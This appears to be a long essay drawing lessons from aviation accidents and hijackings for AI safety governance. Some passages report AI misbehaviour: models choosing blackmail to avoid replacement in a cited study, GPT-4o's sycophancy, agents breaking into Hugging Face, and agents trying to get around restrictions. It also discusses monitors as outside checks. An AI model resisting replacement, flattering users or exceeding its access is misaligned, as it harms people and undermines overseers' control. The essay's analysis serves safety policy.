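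After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly argued that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer replies that if accidents at different reactors are not evidence about a plant's safety, neither are years of safe running at different reactors. He allows that some lessons carry over, such as Fukushima's, which makes designers unlikely to put all of a plant's backup generators underground. But these lessons are fewer and much broader than aviation's, which can concern details as specific as rivets. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he concludes that properly understanding why jetliners do not crash should make people more doubtful about other supposedly ultra-reliable technologies.

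### Changing every copy of a model

AI developers can distribute a fix faster than any airline. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the update to April 25 and the start of its reversal to April 28. The full reversal took about a day, and as with the A320, engineers went back to a version they already knew.

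The episode also shows how hard it is to change only one behavior of a model. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and its usual tests before release had looked good. A mechanic can replace the bearing in an MD-11's engine mount without changing the rest of the aircraft. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and engineers cannot reliably tell in advance which other behaviors an adjustment will affect. They may therefore need to repeat all the tests on a retrained model.

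Developers can avoid some of this by making repairs outside the model, such as limiting which tools it may use, filtering its answers, or adding a monitor, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Such a repair is closer to the MD-11's new bearing. It doesn't change the weights, so earlier evidence about the model keeps more of its value. But the model's tendency to misbehave remains, and the repair has to catch the misbehavior every time.

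None of this works for a model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The FAA could send the A320 order to every known US owner, and an airline that ignored it would have broken the law on every flight. The developer of an open-weight model does not know who has copies or how they have modified them. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and nobody can stop people from using the copies they already have. The danger from a flaw in such a model depends heavily on how much harm one uncorrected copy can do.

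### Seven weeks in the lead

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capabilities. It found that the lead on this index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Accident investigations are much slower. The NTSB took about two years to complete its report on the BlueCruise car crashes of early 2024, nearly the whole period that Epoch's count covers. When it sent its budget request to Congress in April 2026, it had been investigating the Louisville crash for five months, about three times the median stay at the top of the index. If an AI company waited for a final report of this kind, several other models would often have overtaken the one in the report by the time it arrived.

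The comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Investigators published their first findings on the MD-11 after 16 days, and AI developers can also act on early evidence. People also keep using models after more capable ones appear. And a new leading model may be similar in design to the one it overtook.

Someone who expects AI to follow aviation can reply that AI designs are not very different from one another, so a new model is closer to the next 737 than to Concorde. Most leading language models are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers train them in broadly similar ways, first to predict text and then to give answers that people or automated checks rate highly.

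There is good evidence that different models fail in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where they could act on their own. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful actions such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. OpenAI's 2026 finding that models lose track of their instructions over long runs also suggests that models share weaknesses.

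This evidence makes it more likely that what developers learn from one model will help with the next. They still lack what regulators have for airliners, a long record of how often a nearly identical machine fails in ordinary use. Many models will resort to blackmail in a fictional office, but developers can't infer from this how often the next model will do so in a real one. These lessons are broad, more like the advice about backup generators than the knowledge about rivets. The similarity between models is also a risk, because when a company uses one model to check another's work, both may make the same mistake.

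AI developers can turn a failure into a test, as OpenAI did, and run it on every later model within hours. Aircraft makers have no equivalent way to preserve a lesson. These tests offer less protection after a large jump in ability, because a model that can work alone for a week can fail in ways that a model limited to an hour could not, and no test built from the older model's failures will cover them.

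## The 2025 Washington collision and learning when accidents are rare

A regulator can order a repair only after it learns of a problem. As crashes become rarer, they reveal fewer problems, so the airline industry has to learn more from near misses, which are much more common. But near misses leave no wreckage to examine, and the people who know most about one are often the people who caused it. The United States has encouraged these people to report near misses since the 1970s. Even so, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, at a spot that air traffic controllers had warned about.

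### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken a controller's clearance as permission to descend before it was safe. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

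The FAA then began collecting reports of such incidents, but pilots and controllers were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone who works in it. NASA has run the FAA-sponsored Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can file reports. The reporting is non-punitive, meaning that people who report errors are shielded from some or all punishment. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement actions. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was accidental and the person reported it to NASA within ten days and had a clean record for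 the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington crash, explains how NASA turns these reports into warnings. Experts read each report as it comes in and alert the people concerned if a danger looks critical. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove details that could identify anyone, and add the result to a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA also sends notices to authorities that can investigate, holds monthly calls with the industry, and publishes newsletters that companies use in training.

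However, NASA can only pass on warnings. People are willing to tell it about their mistakes because it has no authority over aviation, but this also means it cannot make anyone fix the problems they describe.

### Route 4 and runway 33

On the evening of January 29, 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 from Wichita was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, on the west bank of the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the east bank on Route 4, one of the FAA's recommended helicopter routes. Its pilot was taking an annual flying test with night-vision goggles.

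The tower asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the plane across the river and over Route 4. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airplanes. He told the helicopter crew about the airliner, and the instructor on board replied that they had it in sight. The instructor asked for visual separation, which meant the crew would keep clear of the airliner by eye. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the plane. Because of poor radio reception, the helicopter crew had also not heard that the airliner was heading for a different runway.

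Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked those words. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board.

The helicopter should have been no higher than 200 feet. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters were allowed to be. But even a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach to runway 33, and closer if it strayed over the water. FAA officials testified that the routes were never designed to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, though most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed had assumed they were.

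### What people knew before the crash

The NTSB recommended the helicopter chart in 1986 after a near miss, when controllers cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off from the airport at about the same time. The 727's captain stopped about 130 feet short of the river, and nobody was hurt. The FAA published the chart that year, and its routes had hardly changed by 2025. FAA rules required a review every year, but the agency could not show investigators any record of one.

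In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the approach to runway 33. A group of controllers at the tower then proposed moving that stretch of Route 4 east, over a highway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB found no documents recording the proposal or any reply, so this account rests on group members' interviews and testimony.

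The controllers tried again in 2022. After reviewing automated, radar-based reports of aircraft that came too close to each other, they asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33, where the 2025 collision happened. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023. It accepted other chart changes the group had proposed to reduce noise, but rejected the hotspots because the term applied to traffic on the ground and the specification for helicopter charts did not include them.

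Several other organizations had records of airplanes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport. The figures below come from the NTSB and cover different periods because the underlying records do.

| Record | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| Pilots' reports through their airlines | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 |
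| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |

During the radar count, airlines made 944,179 takeoffs and landings at the airport. About one in 60 involved an encounter by the wider definition, and about one in 11,000 by the narrower one. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot reported to NASA that he had flown over a helicopter about 300 feet below him that controllers had not mentioned. He suggested better separation between airplanes and the helicopters flying along the river.

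The Army's zero is the most worrying figure. Between January 2024 and January 2025, radar tracked 523 helicopter flights on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, and 260 of them went above the altitude limit at least once. The Army unit that routinely flew there had no system for detecting this. Helicopters sometimes set off airliners' alarms, but nobody routinely told the helicopters' operators, who could not report near misses they did not know about.

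Some people also had reasons not to report problems. A former safety specialist at the tower told the NTSB that most cases of aircraft flying too close together went unreported, because managers thought the reports made the tower "look bad". She said she faced retaliation for raising such problems. The tower's operations manager, however, described its safety culture before the crash as "robust".

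The FAA was monitoring collision risk across the country, and its figures for Washington looked good. Airliners carry a system that warns of nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Around Reagan National, pilots received these instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system does not give these instructions below about 900 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 were well below that when they crossed Route 4, so the measure could not detect the most important danger there.

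### Fifty recommendations and two bills

In January 2026 the NTSB's board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The board blamed the FAA for putting the route so close to a runway approach, and for failing to review it or act on recommendations and available data. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it, the workload in the tower and the Army's handling of altimeter errors. It listed an "unsustainable" rate of arrivals at the airport among the contributing factors.

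The FAA acted before the final report came out. It restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. On March 14, 2025, it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts, three days after the NTSB had urged it to close the route whenever airplanes were using runway 33. The controllers' group had proposed moving the same stretch about twelve years earlier.

The other recommendations that need new equipment have moved more slowly. Most aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position about once a second. The NTSB wants them to carry ADS-B In as well, which receives those broadcasts and can show pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB (2026) simulated the accident and found that such a system would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The airliner's actual system gave a less informative alert, and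 the crew did not detect the helicopter until about a second before impact.

In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by 2031 and limit the military's exemption from broadcasting its position, according to AVweb's *Senate Unanimously Passes ROTOR Act*. The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill in February 2026, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under the procedure used. House leaders had a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which gave the FAA more discretion. The NTSB refused to support the first version of the ALERT Act because it did not require ADS-B In, but accepted that a revised version would address its recommendations, according to its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). The House passed the revised bill in April by 396 to 10, according to AEA's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*.

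In October, the Army released its own investigation, which recommended ADS-B In for Army flights over dense urban areas. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reported that the findings strengthened the Senate's position, and that lawmakers would have to start again in 2027 if no bill passed before the session ended. On November 17, House and Senate leaders announced an agreement in principle on the civilian terms, including ADS-B In. The military terms were still unsettled, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, so the requirement was not yet law nearly 22 months after the crash.

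### Amalberti's paradoxes

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher who has applied his ideas to hospitals, argues that the methods that make a dangerous activity safer stop working once the activity is very safe. He calls an activity ultra-safe when it has no more than about one disastrous accident per ten million exposures. By IATA's latest five-year average, airlines worldwide are close to that level.

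In a dangerous activity, the same few mistakes cause accidents repeatedly, so people can count the mistakes and find and remove their common causes. Once the activity is ultra-safe, most of those causes have been dealt with, and the few remaining accidents each tend to come from an unusual combination of small problems that are usually harmless alone, much like Perrow's "normal accidents". Amalberti therefore thinks error reports also become less useful for predicting disasters. Staff may report thousands of small problems, but the reports do not show which will combine next.

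Amalberti's other paradox concerns rules. After a rare disaster, the authorities feel they must do something, and they usually add a rule aimed at that accident. His slides from 2016, *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, express a system's safety as a sum:

*total safety = imposed safety + managed safety*

Amalberti distinguishes imposed safety, which comes from rules and regulations, from managed safety, which comes from people's expertise and ability to handle surprises. He claims that large gains in imposed safety always reduce managed safety, because people who mostly follow procedures get less practice at coping when no procedure fits. An extra rule can then do more harm than good if it addresses an accident that was unlikely to recur. The slides also list "loss of visibility of risk" among the obstacles to becoming ultra-safe, meaning that people stop noticing a danger that has not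 hurt anyone for a long time.

The Washington collision fits this last point well. The Senate Commerce Committee's bill summary, *Rotor Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act*, says the airspace operated for decades without an accident but with thousands of close calls. Hamaad Raza, whose wife died on the airliner, used to reassure her that flying was safe. He told reporters that the industry's record had given him "blind trust", according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

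The Washington collision fits the claim about unpredictable combinations less well. It required a combination of night flying, radio trouble, altimeter errors and a late change of runway that nobody could have predicted, but controllers did not need to predict it to see that helicopters and airplanes were passing too close together. Two midair collisions in 2015, in South Carolina and California, also offered relevant lessons. They killed seven people after controllers made mistakes in situations where pilots could not reliably see and avoid each other. The NTSB asked the FAA to use both cases in training controllers, but in 2022 the FAA said it would not.

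The evidence on rules is also mixed. The 200-foot limit supports Amalberti, because pilots trusted it to provide separation and it did not. So does the tower manager's complaint that outsiders rewrote the tower's procedures after the crash without consulting the people who worked there. But visual separation, which relies on pilots to look out of the window and use their judgment, is almost pure managed safety, and it failed that night. An additional rule closing the route when runway 33 was in use would almost certainly have saved 67 lives.

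### Could near misses have replaced the crash?

One reading of the case is that people can learn from near-miss data what they would otherwise learn from fatal accidents. Controllers learned of the danger from one near miss in 2013, and nine years later they used radar data to mark the exact place where the collision would happen.

This reading looks a little too strong because it relies on hindsight. Analysts counted the 15,214 encounters after the crash, when they knew to look for helicopters near one particular airport. Without the same count for other airports, we cannot tell whether Washington stood out. The count also includes encounters in which pilots could see each other and controllers thought nothing was wrong. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and the national indicator it followed suggested that Washington was safer than average. Near-miss data was useful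 to people who knew the airport well, but not to people watching national totals.

The other reading, that data do not help unless somebody has the authority to act on them, is closer to what went wrong, but the FAA had that authority. The controllers could only propose a change, and neither NASA nor the NTSB could order one, but the FAA drew the routes and took only 44 days to remove this one after the crash. However, nobody at the FAA had to look at the evidence, decide whether the risk was acceptable and put the answer in writing. The proposal to move the route apparently never got a formal answer, and the hotspots were rejected over a question of terminology.

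A crash forces that decision as near misses do not. Moving the route was certain to inconvenience the people who used it, while the accident it would prevent might never have happened. After 67 deaths, the choice was easy. The Comet crashes had a similar effect. An organization can learn from near misses instead of accidents, but near misses will lead it to act as accidents do only if it has decided in advance how to respond to them.

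### Clean records and exposure in AI

AI is nowhere near the stage that Amalberti describes. Its failures are frequent and often alike, as the blackmail experiments showed, so recording errors, finding what they have in common and removing the causes should still bring large gains. His warning about adding rules is a poor argument against regulating AI now, although it may become a better one if AI ever gets as safe as flying. His slides list the half-life of knowledge as 13 years in civil aviation and 2.9 years in the software industry, which gives a rough idea of how much sooner lessons about software go out of date.

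AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale that its critics fear. That could mean that the systems are safe, or that they have had few chances to cause one. Reagan National shows how easy it is to overcount such chances. Most of the safe flights there were no evidence about the danger behind the 2025 collision, which arose only when an airliner was landing on runway 33 while a helicopter was on the nearby stretch of Route 4. The airport handled nearly 300,000 airline takeoffs and landings a year, which made its record without a collision look impressive, but only about 7 percent of landings from the south used that runway, and helicopters flew that stretch little more than once a day.

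Similarly, a billion harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence that an AI agent able to break into computer systems is safe. The relevant exposure is the number of times a model had the ability, access and opportunity to do disastrous harm. If one such run in 100,000 would end in disaster, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that no disaster had occurred after 10,000 runs. Developers also keep releasing more capable models, so the count for the newest abilities starts again near zero.

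AI developers have one advantage over the Army. They can log everything an agent does through its tools, so they need not rely on somebody noticing a near miss and admitting to it. That matters for proposals to create an AI version of NASA's system, because the radar tracks near Washington revealed hundreds of violations that no crew had reported. But the logs will be of little use if each company defines a near miss differently, or if the only people who can act on them are managers who would have to delay a product. A developer could decide beforehand, for example, how many attempts by an agent to get around its restrictions will stop a training run, and who outside the product team has the power to stop it.

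## The Boeing 737 MAX and the market's penalty for crashes

After the collision over the Potomac, the FAA closed the dangerous stretch of helicopter route within weeks. But when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the agency knew within days roughly what had gone wrong and still let the MAX keep flying. Another one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing billions of dollars. Financial penalties like this are one reason to expect companies to make safe products, but AI developers may not face them to the same degree.

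### A little bit of software

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some situations, but Boeing wanted it to feel like the older 737 so that airlines could spend less on training. Engineers therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots. It was supposed to activate when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high.

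The MAX had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one of them, so a single false reading could force the nose down. Boeing counted on pilots to notice and cut the power to the tail surface. Under FAA guidance, they should react within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA about it.

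The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do part of the certification work on an aircraft. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an older system. Boeing later revised MCAS without sending the FAA certification documents describing the change, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers did not.

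Even so, the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. This exposes a weakness in relying on design stability. Regulators examine a new design more closely than a light modification of an old one, so a manufacturer saves time and money if its changes count as light. Downer argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that no rule can perfectly define a light modification.

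### From one crash to two

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, told them which switches to use, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

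A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive to remind pilots what to do if the tail surface moved by itself, but did not mention MCAS. The agency had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design, but considered the reminder enough for the time being. In late November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS was "just a little bit of software" and that a fix might take about six weeks.

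In December 2018, FAA staff estimated the danger of never fixing the MAX. They predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. This was a weaker case for grounding the MAX than it might appear, because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, when the fleet would still be small. If the risk were the same for every aircraft in every year, the estimate would imply only about a 2 percent chance of a crash in the seven months to July among 387 aircraft, the number in service by March.

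The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the true figure had been one in ten, the chance of another crash in those seven months would have been about 20 percent. Boeing's simulator test gave reason to doubt this assumption, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result with the FAA.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had aimed to finish the redesign by April 12. According to The Columbian, an FAA report still under management review at the time of the crash had found that Boeing's documents did not explain MCAS well enough for an independent reviewer to understand it. Governments around the world then grounded the MAX. It was still out of service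 in September 2020, 22 months after Boeing had talked of a six-week fix.

The Lion Air crash met most of the conditions for learning. The industry survived it, investigators had the flight data, and the FAA had the power to ground the fleet. Unlike the officials who let the Comet fly again, the FAA also knew what had gone wrong. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. But the FAA underestimated how urgent the problem was, largely because it regarded pilots as a reliable backup. In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, described the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

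His view had some basis, since a crew had saved the same aircraft the day before the crash. But they had needed a third pilot's help. Airlines also could not return to an earlier version already proven in service, as they did with the A320 in 2025. Grounding the MAX was the only quick way to remove the danger, and it would have been very expensive. Boeing instead delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes.

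### Boeing's losses and the door plug

The grounding of the 737 MAX was expensive for Boeing. Its shares had their biggest two-day fall in almost a decade as the European Union and India suspended MAX flights (Katz, Jasper and Johnsson, 2019). Garuda Indonesia said it was canceling an order for 49 of the aircraft, worth about $5 billion, because passengers were asking about the plane, according to Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model*. By September 2020 Boeing had lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020).

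On January 5, 2024, less than five years after the Ethiopian crash, a section of fuselage called a door plug broke off an Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The seats next to the hole happened to be empty, and nobody died. Early evidence suggested that crucial bolts were missing.

Downer found the missing bolts more worrying than a subtle engineering failure would have been. Unlike an epistemic accident, leaving out bolts is an ordinary mistake that factory checks should catch. He was wary of concluding much from one event, but thought it fitted other signs that Boeing's culture had declined.

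The door plug failure had nothing to do with MCAS, and Boeing may well have permanently learned the specific lesson of the MCAS crashes. If Downer is right, Boeing lost billions of dollars without learning the broader lesson about putting safety ahead of schedules and costs. Shareholders and customers can punish a company severely without knowing which of its habits caused an accident.

By spring 2024, Boeing's chief executive was leaving and Airbus had nearly 62 percent of the market for narrow-body jets, according to Van Doren and Weisman (2024). They did not expect Boeing to win back much ground soon, because airlines prefer to fly similar aircraft, which makes training cheaper. The same preference makes it costly for an airline to leave Boeing, so airlines may be slow to do so after a crash.

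### Measuring the penalty

A fall in a company's share price after a crash does not show how much the crash cost it, since the whole market may have fallen that day. Economists deal with this by using an event study. They first look at a period before the crash and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. They then compare its actual return, meaning its percentage change in value, with the return they would have expected that day:

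*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1 percent, the share should fall by 1.2 percent. If the share actually falls by 4 percent, its abnormal return is −2.8 percent. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value gives the loss in dollars.

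Other news can move a share price on any day, so researchers average the results over many crashes and check whether the average is larger than chance would produce. They often add up several days' abnormal returns, because investors may need time to find out what happened. The result reflects everything investors expect the crash to cost the company, including lost customers, lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and new regulations.

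In a 1989 study, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes by who was at fault. The Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity* summarizes an early version of the study, which covered US airlines. Chalk (1987) made the same distinction for aircraft manufacturers in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*.

| Companies | Crashes | Average abnormal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines, pilot error | 31, from 1964 to 1979 | 2.4 percent ($7.3 million) |
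| Airlines not at fault | 25, from 1964 to 1979 | None |
| Manufacturers at fault | 19, from 1966 to 1981 | 3.8 percent ($21.3 million) |

Investors therefore seem to have distinguished airlines that caused their crashes from airlines that were unlucky. Mitchell and Maloney attributed 34 percent of the loss after crashes caused by pilot error to higher insurance premiums, and the rest to lost business and goodwill. Chalk likewise concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of the manufacturers' losses.

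These penalties are real but small. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that an airline's loss in value was tiny compared with a crash's total cost to society. They found little or no fall in demand for the airline's flights before the United States deregulated its airlines, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give Borenstein and Zimmerman's average loss in share value as $4.5 million. For a crash that killed 100 people, that would be $45,000 per death.

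Some researchers doubt that the share-price movements encourage safety at all. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attribute them to short-term trading. A student thesis by Businskyte (2025), *Turbulence Ahead?*, covered accidents worldwide from 2015 to 2025 and found no significant share-price reaction on average. That average could hide large losses for a few companies, and Boeing's loss was clearly large. But regulators had grounded its best-selling jet, so the loss reflects the grounding as much as customers' worries.

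Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) found in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* that some passengers switch to direct competitors after a crash, but that crashes also harm other airlines. Each airline therefore has some reason to want its rivals to be safe. This may help explain Savage's observation in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines rarely compete openly on safety.

### Would customers punish an AI developer?

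Most people who die in an airline crash are the airline's customers, and other customers can easily imagine themselves on the same flight. But AI can harm people who have never used it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed another company, and someone using ChatGPT to write emails had little reason to feel less safe.

Blame is also harder to assign in AI than in aviation. The airline studies found a penalty mainly where investors could tell who was at fault, and aviation has official investigators to help them. After an AI incident, the developer can blame the customer who gave an agent too much access, the company that built the surrounding software, or the victim's weak security.

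Buyers also can't easily judge how safe an AI model is. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft either, but they can rely on a regulator's approval and a long public record of accidents. Companies choosing an AI model can compare price and performance far more easily than the chance of a rare disaster. A break-in by an AI agent may even impress some buyers, because it shows what the model can do.

However, customers may find it easier to leave an AI developer than to leave Boeing. An airline that switches manufacturers must buy aircraft and retrain pilots, while a business can often switch to another company's model by changing its software. If buyers came to care about safety, they could switch quickly.

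There is little evidence yet about what the 2026 incidents cost. The best figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has filed an S-1, the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the risks from autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, when the Hugging Face breach occurred, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Over the same period, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Quarterly figures like these are usually unaudited.

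Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth. We can't tell from these figures whether the incidents put customers off, partly because some of the growth may have come from customers who left OpenAI. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish similar accounts.

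Valuations are no more informative. Press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, but that range was a forecast of what investors would pay. Neither company was publicly traded in July, so researchers can't run an ordinary event study of the breach. They could study listed companies that own stakes in AI developers, but those companies' other businesses would obscure the effect.

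### Insurance, liability and public listing

The penalties for AI developers could become stronger. If courts make developers pay for the harm their systems do, harming people who aren't customers would also cost them money. Insurers would then have reason to inspect safety practices and charge careless companies more, much as airlines' premiums rose after pilot error. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, investors can respond to an incident within minutes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027.

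These penalties would work best for accidents that a company could afford to pay for. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can lose no more than it is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $2 trillion could pay for at most a fifth of it, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it no financial reason to worry about the rest.

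Public shareholders may also have little say over how a developer operates. Anthropic's founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can sell their shares after an incident but can't outvote the founders. The founders could delay a profitable model they thought was unsafe, or release one that other shareholders thought was too dangerous.

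## Hijacking and opponents who adapt to the fix

Hijackers can learn about a new rule and choose a method it does not cover, whereas a crack in an aircraft does not change in response to an inspection order. Engineers call protection against accidents *safety* and protection against people who intend harm *security*. Aviation has improved both, but its gains in security have been less durable.

### Closing one of two routes

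Suppose random faults cause a system to fail ten times a year, six times through route A and four times through route B. If engineers close route A, failures fall by 60 percent, to four a year.

Now suppose an attacker makes ten attempts a year. Route A works half the time and route B works 40 percent of the time, so he always uses A and succeeds five times. When engineers close A, he switches to B and succeeds four times. The repair that cut random failures by 60 percent has cut successful attacks by only 20 percent, and it would not have cut them at all if B had been as easy as A. Engineers could not have learned about B from past attacks, because nobody had yet used it.

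The example leaves out the possibility that the attacker gives up. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, express the choice as a simple inequality. A crime is more likely if

*p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost*

where *p* is the offender's estimate of the chance of success and the cost is what he suffers if he fails. With a 30 percent chance of success, the benefit has to be more than 2.3 times the cost. With a 5 percent chance, it has to be more than 19 times the cost. Defenders can therefore discourage an attacker without closing every route, which nobody can do to a fatigue crack. But they lose this advantage against someone who does not mind prison or death. His cost is close to zero, so almost any chance of success is worth taking.

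### The hijacking wave

The first recorded hijacking of a US airliner was in May 1961, when a flight from Miami to Key West was diverted to Cuba. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* records seven more by the end of 1967 and 124 from 1968 to 1972. Most early hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to avoid prosecution.

The FAA set up a task force on hijacking in February 1969. According to Koerner's *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013), the airlines had enough political influence to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers, so the task force needed a form of screening that most travelers would not notice. John Dailey, the FAA's chief psychologist, studied more than seventy past hijackings to find out what the hijackers had in common. The resulting system, described in Reighard and Dailey's *Task force deterrence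 of air piracy* (1978), combined a behavioral profile with a metal detector.

A profile works best if hijackers do not know what is in it. The FAA and the airlines tried to keep this one secret, but some of its dozen or so characteristics became public, including paying in cash and buying a one-way ticket. A hijacker who had read about these two could avoid matching them by paying by check and buying a round-trip ticket.

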